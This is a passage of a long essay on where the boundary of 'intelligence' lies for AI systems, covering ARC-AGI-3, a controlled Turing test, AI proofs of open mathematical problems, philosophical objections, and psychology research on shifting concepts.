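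An ordinary adult, who is usually accepted as intelligent, might also fail the same definition, which requires being able to acquire any skill that some human can. The Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. This can be true even if no single person solved every game.

The designers may have found a different weakness from the one they were looking for. They intended the games to test reasoning and made them turn-based so that perception wouldn't matter. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception affects the results more than planning does, since people see a picture while many of these systems receive thousands of numbers. The designers answer that models can clearly read the grids, because Claude Opus 4.6 nearly completed one game once it had the right software. That shows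 perception needn't stop a model, but it could still affect how well the model does.

### How to tell the difference

The Foundation is aiming ARC-AGI-4 at what it calls the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. Low scores when it comes out won't prove that it measures intelligence. If the designers choose a task because machines can't do it, the machines' failure is weak evidence of that.

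A better test would use skills that nobody had chosen with machines in mind. Researchers could collect unfamiliar games, notations and practical tasks, keep those that most people can learn in an hour, and only then try them on models. If ARC-AGI-3 measures general learning ability, models that score higher on it should need less practice on the new tasks. Chollet asked for something like this in 2019, when he admitted that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict anything outside the test.

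OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Chollet could attribute the model's mathematical skill to training, since computers can check proofs and so provide plenty of practice. But according to Faisal, the Foundation now says that recent AI proofs draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, including planning, memory and exploration. If so, the model probably had much of what the games require, and the standard setup kept those abilities from showing in its score.

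Researchers could also take two copies of one model and train only one of them on thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3. That copy would presumably score higher on the test. If it also needed less practice than the other copy to learn the unrelated tasks, the games would have taught it something general. Otherwise, the higher score would show only that the training had added another skill.

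## Language models: the exclusion in dispute

Deep Blue could only play chess, and the programs that won the ARC contests could do little except ARC puzzles. A language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Narrowness is a weaker reason for excluding it, because the same model can chat, write software and prove theorems. The method of exclusion normally starts from a verdict that everyone shares, but some people now count the best language models as intelligent, while others insist that they only seem intelligent.

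### Milestones that convinced nobody

In September 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander went through the achievements that people had once said would prove a machine intelligent. His list, in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, includes chess and several more recent examples:

- **Conversation.** ELIZA was already fooling people in the 1960s. Alexander expected language models to pass a full Turing test within a year or two, if they couldn't already, and he expected nobody to care.
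- **Pronoun puzzles.** In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", it means the suitcase. In the 2010s several AI scientists said that no machine would solve such puzzles without true understanding. When a language model did, they suggested that its training data had contained the answers.
- **Art and poetry.** GPT-4 could produce both, but it seemed only to blend what people had already made.
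- **New proofs.** Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry found some, but only for certain kinds of geometry problem, and few people cared about the results.
- **Science.** DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, and people called it mechanical. A system from the Japanese company Sakana wrote whole research papers, which experts found trivial.

Alexander offers three explanations. Perhaps intelligence is surprisingly easy to mimic. Perhaps people are too proud to admit that a machine has it. Or perhaps intelligence always consists of parts that are not themselves intelligent, so that anything looks like search, statistics or pattern matching once we know how it works. He thinks all three are partly true but leans towards the last.

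The claim that a machine only mimics intelligence is sometimes easy to check. Anyone who suspected a model had memorized the pronoun puzzles could write new ones, and Alexander knew of nobody who still thought language models couldn't handle pronouns. Pride is harder to detect, because a proud critic and a careful one might raise the same objection to any single success. It would help to see whether the critic also raises it when a person or a crow does something similar.

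Alexander's preferred explanation is close to McDermott's defence of Deep Blue, and it shows that "it's only pattern matching" is not enough to exclude anything. He also suspects that "intelligence" is a meaningless concept, but that doesn't follow, since physicists can explain what heat is even though no single molecule is hot.

### A controlled Turing test

Half of Alexander's forecast about conversation came true six months later. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges exchange typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes say which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers, played 1,023 games.

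The machines were ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's Llama 3.1. In some games the model received only brief instructions to convince the judge that it was human. In others it also had the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, usually answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge took the machine for the human.

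| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | All games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used its persona, judges picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. If they had guessed at random, they would have picked each half the time.

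Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a test of "humanlikeness" rather than a direct test of intelligence. That looks like the other half of Alexander's forecast, that people would respond to a pass by deciding the test was wrong. But their results give a good reason for deciding so. ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows a few simple rules, did about as well as GPT-4o, and hardly anyone would call those two equally intelligent. Some judges chose ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. GPT-4.5 succeeded twice as often when instructed to seem less knowledgeable. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and mostly made small talk.

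These results also give independent support to Sritriratanarak and Garcia's claim that Turing was wrong to infer intelligence from skill at conversation.

Jones and Bergen don't think their models won by superficial tricks alone, because in every game the machine had to seem more human than an actual person. This argument isn't very convincing, because judges explained their choices by writing style more often than by anything else, and if they go by style, a machine with the right slang can beat a student who types in full sentences. The experiment rules out one argument for excluding language models, that they can't keep up a humanlike conversation for five minutes.

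### Problems with no answer to copy

Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it. On this view, language models should fail at truly new problems. Open problems in mathematics are a good test, since nobody has published a solution for a model to memorize.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that its model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. Of the 372, 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and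 probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In early December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AIs, or people with heavy help from AI, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. Only a few years earlier, people had mocked the leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers.

Leech and colleagues found that only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which a computer can find by trying one case after another until one disproves the conjecture. This weakens the comparison with Deep Blue, which critics could say won by searching through millions of moves. OpenAI's model also needed only about three hours of ordinary computing per result, which rules out enormous teams of agents working in parallel.

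djbinder includes problems that people solved with a lot of help from AI, so OpenAI's release is better evidence of what machines can do alone.

The mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his own techniques in two of OpenAI's solutions. The technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer calls both solutions "deeply creative" and says the two problems could hardly be further apart.

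A critic could say that the model was still recombining things it had read. But Sauer opens with a common saying among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and applies them again and again. If using known techniques in unexpected places doesn't count as intelligent, Sauer's own work doesn't count either. The parrot objection originally implied a testable prediction that turned out to be false. Weakening the objection to fit the new proofs would exclude human mathematicians, who are accepted cases of intelligence.

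### The case that human-level intelligence has arrived

In February 2026, before any of these proofs, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models already had human-level intelligence. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing test) and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

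They start by informally defining a system as generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. It must perform well in fields as different as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary", but they think people can still recognize clear cases, such as humans, who are generally intelligent, and pocket calculators, which aren't.

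They don't rely on a single test. People judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and the San Diego group want to judge machines in the same way. Johnson, in the university's account of the article, describes the three levels of evidence they use:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
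- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They concluded that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that requiring the last would be unfair because few humans reach it. The proofs that came later that year are arguably at that level, though only in mathematics.

Much of the article deals with features that critics say the models lack.

| Feature that models supposedly lack | The San Diego group's reply |
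| --- | --- |
| A body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. |
| Goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi answered only when someone asked. |
| Reliability | People have false memories and biases, and assert them confidently. |
| Efficient learning | A chess master who needed ten years is as good as one who needed one. |
| A model of the world | It is enough to be able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. |

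Most of these replies try to name an intelligent being that lacks the feature. This is the right way to argue, since only an accepted case of intelligence without the feature can show that the feature is unnecessary. The argument works best against requiring reliability, because every human makes mistakes.

Hawking is a weaker example because he had a body, as Will Conner points out in a comment on the Daily Nous post, and he moved normally until his twenties. His case shows that an adult can stay intelligent while hardly moving, but not that anything could become intelligent without ever having had a body. The San Diego group add that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, which may be right, though nobody has met such an alien.

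The chess masters example shows only that two people can end up equally skilled. By Chollet's definition, if both had the same background, the one who reached that skill in a year would be more intelligent, so the example won't persuade anyone who agrees with him.

Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that the group define general intelligence by what humans can do and then reject the demand for a body as biased towards humans. They could reply that moving an arm is not a cognitive task, but they would then have to say what makes a task cognitive. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post whose author objects more to the question than to the argument, also complains that they move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same.

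### Whether the lookup table qualifies

The most troublesome example is the Oracle of Delphi, which the group describe as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. They say people would regard anything that could accurately answer any question as profoundly intelligent. But Block's conversation machine nearly fits this description, and almost everyone who hears how it works denies that it is intelligent.

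The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised this objection in the replies at Daily Nous. If intelligence is defined as the ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks, a large enough lookup table meets the definition, at least for tasks people can do by typing. The table would even have a model of the world by the group's standard, because its stored replies would include sensible answers about what would happen if things were different.

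But the group also write that people infer intelligence from behaviour, which suggests a better version of their argument. If behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, an imaginary lookup table that behaves intelligently doesn't undermine that evidence, just as an imaginary metal that passes an assay doesn't discredit the assay. Shieber calculated that no table in this universe could hold a long, unpredictable conversation, so a real machine that can must work in some other way.

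Maudlin agrees that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says we must also consider where the behaviour comes from. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, Maudlin thinks behaviour that would show intelligence in a person needn't show it in a machine that engineers built.

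He is right that this information matters, but how much depends on what else could explain the behaviour. The shopper knows how someone could make a wax apple and can cut one open to check. With language models, the obvious alternative is that they are recombining their training text, and the proofs of open problems count against that. Maudlin also writes that language models prove that an unintelligent system can behave well without being larger than the universe. This assumes that they are unintelligent, which is in dispute. People exclude the table because of how it works, and language models work differently.

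### Feser and the missing assay

The philosopher Edward Feser replied to the San Diego group in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report. He argues that a good definition has to separate the real thing from imitations. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove he has found gold, because pyrite would meet it too. Feser says the group makes the same mistake. It treats chess programs and calculators as examples of narrow intelligence, although many critics think such machines only mimic intelligence, and the group's definition gives no way to tell who is right.

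This is a fair criticism. A definition based on what a system can do will not persuade anyone who thinks a mimic could do the same things.

Feser himself defines intelligence as the connected capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason logically from one proposition to another. He says skill at mathematics or language follows from these capacities, just as water is clear and liquid because of its chemical composition. He adds that something with a different essence might have the same features, and gives heavy water as an example. It is a poor example, because a molecule of heavy water also has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, and differs only in that the hydrogen atoms are heavier. Chemists count heavy hydrogen as hydrogen for the same reason that they counted two weights of lead as one element.

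Feser's definition can serve as a test only if someone can apply it to a machine without already knowing whether the machine is intelligent. The part about logical reasoning seems easy to apply. A proof moves by logical steps from one proposition to another, and Lean can check the steps, so a model that proves theorems appears to reason logically. Feser would deny that it really does. Like Searle, he holds that a computer responds only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meanings. He accepts that people can often cause these programs to make mistakes, and that more data or better algorithms might prevent this, but he says the result would only be a more convincing simulation.

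So Feser's claim about computers, not his definition, excludes language models, and it excludes all of them in advance, whatever they do. With gold, we can rule out pyrite by a test, since it shatters under a hammer, and a lump that passed every test would be gold. Feser could answer with Putnam's example of a metal that passes every test available to Archimedes and still isn't gold. But a modern chemist can name a further test that the metal fails, and Feser doesn't name one for machines.

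Feser thinks no test is necessary. We know that the stage magicians Penn and Teller don't perform real magic because we know their methods are sleight of hand and illusion, not because we infer it as the best explanation of the evidence. He says that computers likewise use methods that can only produce a simulation.

The comparison works for magic because everyone agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic, but people disagree about whether physical processes can produce intelligence. Neurons respond to chemical and electrical signals, and it is no more obvious how they grasp meaning than how a computer could. Feser answers this in his book *Immortal Souls* by arguing that the human intellect is not material. If he is right, his exclusion might be correct, but it would rest on a theory of the human mind and not on findings about language models. Penn and Teller also know how their tricks work,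 whereas Leon Bergen, quoted by Johnson, says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful".

### What an odd failure shows

Critics find language models' mistakes telling because they are often ones no person would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that such mistakes don't by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and they call it more general if it works for a wider range of goals and surroundings. Because there are so many possible goals and no neutral way to weigh them, they don't think anyone can rank all systems on a single scale. They call AI "strange" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways people aren't used to.

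Their main example comes from image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that nobody sees a difference, but a program that labelled the original correctly will get the altered version wrong. Critics concluded that such programs had never learned what the objects were. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to 2019 experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to patterns people can't see. They also compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly all humans without making anyone doubt that humans are intelligent.

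Clever Hans is a problem for this argument because he also responded consistently to something people hadn't noticed, yet he couldn't do arithmetic. But his cue came from a person who knew the answer. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied are in the picture itself, so a program can use them even if nobody has told it what the picture shows.

When Hans wore blinkers, he got nearly everything wrong, which showed that all his right answers had depended on watching people. If a program mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, the mistake shows only that it has a weak spot, unless someone can also show that its correct answers depend on the same flaw. A critic who gets a language model to make a mistake should therefore ask whether the mistake shows how the model usually gets things right.

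Chilson and Schwitzgebel are just as cautious about high scores. Language models do better than the average person on IQ tests, but a good score is at most a sign of wider abilities in humans, as a long digit span is in children. By the same reasoning, a model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be excellent evidence of mathematical ability but weak evidence that the model could run a school. The San Diego group partly avoid this problem by looking at several fields, but most of the expert-level achievements they list are ones that academics admire and that someone can do in writing.

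On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, hardly anything completely lacks intelligence. They say that even the simplest system that uses information to reach a goal will succeed in some surroundings, and this presumably includes the thermostat. They also deny that a system either has or lacks general intelligence, so they would not answer the *Nature* article's question with a yes or a no. They would want to know which goals and surroundings the person asking has in mind.

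### When solving a problem stops being a sign of understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration about AI. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that it came a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in the subject. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

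The medallists accept that language models can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. They object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because for mathematicians solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They complain that companies often rush to announce solutions, without explaining the new ideas or properly crediting earlier work. They also worry that true-or-false verdicts will accumulate faster than anyone can learn from them.

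The declaration concerns the aims of mathematics. The medallists want to protect human understanding, and they do not say that AI lacks intelligence. But they are revising a criterion after a machine met it, much as happened with chess after Deep Blue. They write that solving a famous problem "has been a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods", and they now warn against relying on that sign. A person who proved a great theorem could normally also explain it, teach it and suggest what to work on next, so there was little need to check for those abilities separately.

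There are two reasons to think this is more than an excuse. The first is that some mathematicians held the view long before AI could threaten them. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding and not just to collect proved theorems. The second is what happened in November. If solving a problem is separate from understanding it, mathematicians might learn little from the solution to a famous problem. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as millions of lines of Lean code. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls it unreadable to humans.

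Other AI proofs have taught people something, as Sauer's reaction shows. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's papers would find many new uses for them.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for producing papers. He writes that it would be strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for being good at what they reward. This is a fair criticism of the profession, but it doesn't show that the medallists are wrong about what mathematics is for.

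Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a more serious objection in the other response. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb. If Nguyen is right, they could come to accept the Riemann proof in the same way, and understanding would be no more fixed a criterion than solving problems was.

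The medallists say they hope a new result will end up in a textbook that a graduate student could study. Someone could ask an AI to turn the 250,000 pages into such a book. If the AI succeeded, the medallists would have to grant that it had served their goal, or revise the criterion again.

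## Why the boundary moves with the cases, and when it should

The Fields medallists stopped treating a solved problem as a reliable sign of insight soon after machines began solving famous problems. AI researchers have complained about this kind of timing since the 1970s. In 1979 Pamela McCorduck, an early historian of the field, described "a chorus of critics" who said "that's not thinking" whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts.

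The best-known version of the complaint is "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". John McCarthy may not have coined it, although three well-known books on AI credit him, all relying on an article by Vardi. O'Toole (2024) reports in *Quote* that the earliest attribution to McCarthy dates from October 2011, just after he died.

The computer scientist Larry Tesler came up with a shorter version around 1970. He writes in his *CV* that he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", though people usually quote it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". He was describing people who define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence, and he thought they treated the abilities of animals the same way.

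The two wordings mean different things. "AI" is partly the name of a research field, and researchers can drop a problem from their field because somebody has solved it. Early AI researchers wrote programs to factor polynomials and integrate functions. The programs worked so well that the subject moved to another branch of computer science, the study of algorithms, and nobody had to change their mind about intelligence. Tesler's own wording is about intelligence. Anyone who adopted it as a definition would have to say that people became slightly less intelligent when the pocket calculator appeared, because adding numbers no longer counted as intelligence.

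O'Toole also lists anonymous sayings from the 1980s, including "If it's useful, it isn't AI" and "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI". They differ on what makes an ability stop counting as AI. Language models work and are useful, yet people still call them AI, so the versions about success and usefulness are wrong about them. The version about understanding may still be right, since nobody can explain in detail how the models do what they do. It resembles McDermott's point about chess programs, that a process looks unintelligent once people can see its steps.

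The modern form of the complaint is that critics keep moving the goalposts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) opens with a friend of the writer saying that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. They probably would have, but they would have been assuming that abilities that go together in humans also go together in AI. They might have judged it differently after using it for a month.

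Moving the boundary can also have legal consequences. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights depend on when OpenAI reaches "artificial general intelligence", and a panel of experts has to verify any announcement that it has done so. OpenAI's charter defines the term as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If the experts raise their standard for "outperform" with each new model, the announcement could come years later than under their original standard.

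### People who had just read about AI

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether news about machines changes people's criteria. Their five studies, published in 2023, had a total of 5,111 participants. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the work.

Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They expected people to think that AI shares ten of them, such as using logic and remembering things, and to see the other ten, such as holding beliefs, having a sense of humour and feeling love, as distinctively human. A survey of 200 people confirmed this. About 800 others then read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who read about trees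 did.

Later studies looked at other explanations, such as participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In one study, simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect as the article.

Santoro and Monin call their finding the AI effect, but Tesler described something different. They asked what is essential to being human, not what intelligence is or whether a machine has it. Someone could think that feeling love is essential to being human and has nothing to do with intelligence.

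The researchers had also predicted that people who read about AI would give lower ratings to logic, language and the other shared attributes, but those readers didn't. This result counts against the simplest account of the AI effect, in which people discard an ability as soon as a machine has it, at least as it applies to their idea of humanity.

The result is still good evidence of boundary drift in that idea, because readers learn nothing new about people from an article about software. The participants put more weight on some attributes without putting less on others. Similarly, exclusions can add requirements to a definition but never remove any.

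The drift can also go the other way. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines had social and emotional abilities, people credited them with humanlike minds and then judged actual people to be less human. This happened less when the machines also had abilities that no human has. So what a machine can do seems to partly determine whether people group themselves with it or set themselves apart. Santoro and Monin note in their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that they collected their data before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They don't know whether people who now use such models every day would react the same way.

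### Blue dots and purple dots

Experiments with coloured dots show boundary drift more clearly, because people have no pride at stake in where blue begins. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots for half a second each. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and the students had to say whether each was blue. For one group, half of the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the other, that share fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% from trial 351 onwards. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had called not blue at the start, while the first group's judgements had hardly changed.

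The team then tried to prevent this. They told 39 students beforehand whether blue dots would become rarer. In a study of 91 students, they asked some to judge the same dot the same way each time, and offered some of these a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. In another study, they made blue dots rarer suddenly. The boundary moved every time. The money seems to have helped a little. In the team's statistical model, the figure for the shift was 15.3 for students who could win a bonus, 22.0 for those given no special instructions, and 27.8 for those asked to be consistent but offered no money.

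The same thing happened with other concepts. As threatening faces became rarer, 48 students began to see neutral faces as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rarer, students rejected more of the borderline ones.

One explanation, which Albrecht and Spektor discuss in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, is that people combine two comparisons. They judge where a dot lies between the extremes they have seen, and also how it ranks among the dots they have seen recently. This is called range–frequency theory. Suppose that colour runs from 0 (most purple) to 1 (most blue), and that people give the two comparisons equal weight:

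$$J = \frac{R + F}{2}$$

R is the dot's position in the range, F is the fraction of recent dots that are less blue, and J is the average of R and F. People say "blue" if J is above 0.5. When the dots are spread evenly, a dot at position x has R = x and F = x, so the boundary is at 0.5. Now suppose that 94% of the dots come from the purple half. A dot at position x in that half has F = 0.94 × 2x = 1.88x, so J = 1.44x. J passes 0.5 at x ≈ 0.35, so the boundary has moved from 0.5 to about 0.35 although no dot has changed colour.

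The theory also predicts that if even bluer dots appear while blue dots become rarer, borderline dots will move down in the range, which should offset their rise in rank. Albrecht and Spektor report that Levari tested this kind of change in 2022 and found that it reduced or removed the effect.

Later work has also found limits. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the results of 51 people, each of whom did it twice. Without feedback, the boundary moved as it had in 2018. When people were told after every dot whether they were right, the boundary moved in the opposite direction, so they called fewer dots blue as blue became rare. An earlier pilot had estimated the shift at 0.6 standard deviations without feedback and 1.2 with it.

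Lyu and colleagues think that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice their mistakes instead. When blue dots are rare, most mistakes are calling a purple dot blue, so people with feedback become more cautious about saying "blue". A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had the feedback version first did not widen the concept afterwards.

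The effect may also depend on what people are judging. Albrecht and Spektor report that researchers have found it in judgements of women's body size but not of men's.

The most relevant experiment for intelligence may be one in which Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, and the 22 students taking part became stricter about what they called blue. If people judge machines the same way, they will become stricter about what they call intelligent as impressive machines become common. This would produce the AI effect without any pride or fear. However, nobody seems to have tried the experiment with machines, and unlike the dots, which varied only in colour, a machine can be better than its predecessor in one respect and worse in another.

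Feedback wouldn't solve the problem. It also moved the boundary, and the experimenters could give it only because they had decided in advance that blue began halfway along the scale. To give feedback about intelligence, someone would first have to decide where its boundary is.

Levari and colleagues regard some shifts as reasonable. A shopper should start to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce, but a radiologist shouldn't start to call harmless spots tumours because tumours have become rare. People use "intelligent" both with a standard that should shift and with one that shouldn't. A buyer who compares the intelligence of chess programs can reasonably expect more each year. But if someone says that a program can reason, the release of a better one doesn't make that claim false.

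### Monsters in geometry

The students who judged dots had no definition to revise. Imre Lakatos studied people who did. *Proofs and Refutations*, which he published in the 1960s, is an imaginary classroom discussion of a formula about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces:

$$V - E + F = 2$$

V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The formula also works for pyramids, prisms and many other solids.

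The formula V − E + F = 2 doesn't work for a square picture frame. Suppose the frame consists of four straight pieces, each with four long faces, which meet at slanted joints. Each joint has four corners, so the frame has 16 corners. It has 32 edges, four around each joint and four along each piece. The four pieces have 16 faces between them. So V − E + F is 16 − 32 + 16, which is 0.

One of Lakatos's students refuses to accept this as a counterexample. He says the frame is a monster, not a real polyhedron, and redefines "polyhedron" to exclude it. When somebody finds another awkward solid, he changes the definition again. Lakatos called this monster-barring. It keeps the formula true, but nobody learns anything about frames or why the formula works for cubes.

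A better response is to go back to the proof and find the step that fails. In the proof that the class discusses, one removes a face of the solid, imagines that the rest is made of rubber, and stretches it out flat. This works for a cube but not for the frame, because of the hole through the middle. So the proof covers only solids that can be flattened in this way. That is also a restriction, but it comes with a reason, and the reason suggests that the number of holes matters. For a solid with g holes running through it, mathematicians found that

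$$V - E + F = 2 - 2g$$

as long as the individual faces have no holes in them. The formula gives 0 for the picture frame, and it predicts −2 for a frame with two windows, which anyone can check by counting.

Deep Blue was an apparent counterexample to the belief that great chess requires general intelligence. A monster-barrer would defend the belief by saying that Deep Blue wasn't really playing chess. The alternative is to identify the assumption that failed, which was that no player could search through enough moves to play well without recognizing patterns. That assumption could still hold for games with far more possible moves, such as Go.

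### Neptune, and a planet that wasn't there

Lakatos later applied a similar standard to scientific theories, and called revisions progressive or degenerating. The blogger gus1365199 uses this distinction to defend the ARC tests, and takes ancient astronomy as the example of degeneration. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe explained the planets' movements by adding epicycles, small circles that turned on larger ones. The epicycles fitted existing observations but, according to the blogger, predicted nothing new. The discovery of Neptune is the example of a progressive revision.

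A revision can be progressive and still turn out to be wrong, because Lakatos's distinction only shows whether the revision risks being refuted. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the astronomers who predicted Neptune, later used much the same reasoning to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. He proposed another unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Astronomers could look for Vulcan just as they had looked for Neptune, but they didn't find it because it doesn't exist.

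Gus1365199 also thinks that machines can reveal criteria, such as those for friendship, that people already use without noticing. In a seminar on AI companions, a student who had made close friends online, entirely through text, realized that they had always assumed they would meet these friends if one of them travelled near the other, which nobody expects of a chatbot.

We can test whether the student invented this condition to exclude chatbots by checking whether it also applies to people. It does, since the student would have been hurt to learn that a friend had come to town and not got in touch. The same test works for intelligence. If a critic says that a machine must be able to explain its answers, the critic's case is stronger because teachers have long asked this of their pupils.

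### Five checks

An exclusion can go wrong at any step of the loop that this method follows. Someone can misdescribe the case, fail to say what it lacks, choose the criterion to suit the verdict, add a clause that does nothing else, or forget to check that humans still qualify. Each mistake suggests a question:

1. **Is the case correctly described?** People should look at what the system does, and not at a story about it.
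2. **Does the critic name the missing feature?** Somebody who disagrees about the verdict should be able to look for the feature. "It doesn't really think" isn't enough.
3. **Did anyone state the criterion beforehand?** If so, they can't have designed it to exclude this case.
4. **Does it predict failures elsewhere?** A system that lacks something important should also do badly at other tasks that need it.
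5. **Do humans meet the same standard?** If most adults don't, the criterion is too strict.

Two episodes in the history of science show how far we can rely on the third question. A decades-old definition supported Berzelius when he insisted that chlorine contained hidden oxygen, but he was wrong. Bacon was right to limit heat to the motion of small particles, although he did so only to save a favourite idea from his own counterexamples.

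Stating a criterion early is therefore neither enough nor strictly necessary. It matters most before anyone has tested the criterion's predictions, because until then there is little other evidence that the critic didn't choose the criterion to fit a verdict already reached. Once the predictions have come true or failed, when the criterion was stated matters much less.

The same questions apply to people who want to call a machine intelligent. Herbert Simon, for example, relaxed his criterion for thinking after he saw how Deep Blue played.

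### Holding humans to the same standard

The philosopher Cameron Buckner describes one way people go wrong on the fifth question. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), he argues that critics of neural networks often compare them with an inflated idea of what humans can do, a bias he calls anthropofabulation.

Buckner took the idea from animal psychology. In an earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, he describes experiments that compared children with chimpanzees. The children sat on the lap of someone they knew while another human tested them, whereas the chimpanzees faced strangers of a different species through a plastic screen. Researchers who think human reasoning doesn't depend on such comforts are likely to ignore the difference.

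Buckner's main example with machines is the complaint that they need too much data. A standard collection for training image-recognition programs contains 14 million labelled pictures, while a child seems to learn what a toy is from a single example. But the child may play with the toy for ten minutes. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 distinct images a second, so ten minutes gives 6,000 to 7,200 views from many angles. Since the brain also replays memories during sleep, Buckner concludes that it might be fair to count the ten minutes as tens of thousands of examples.

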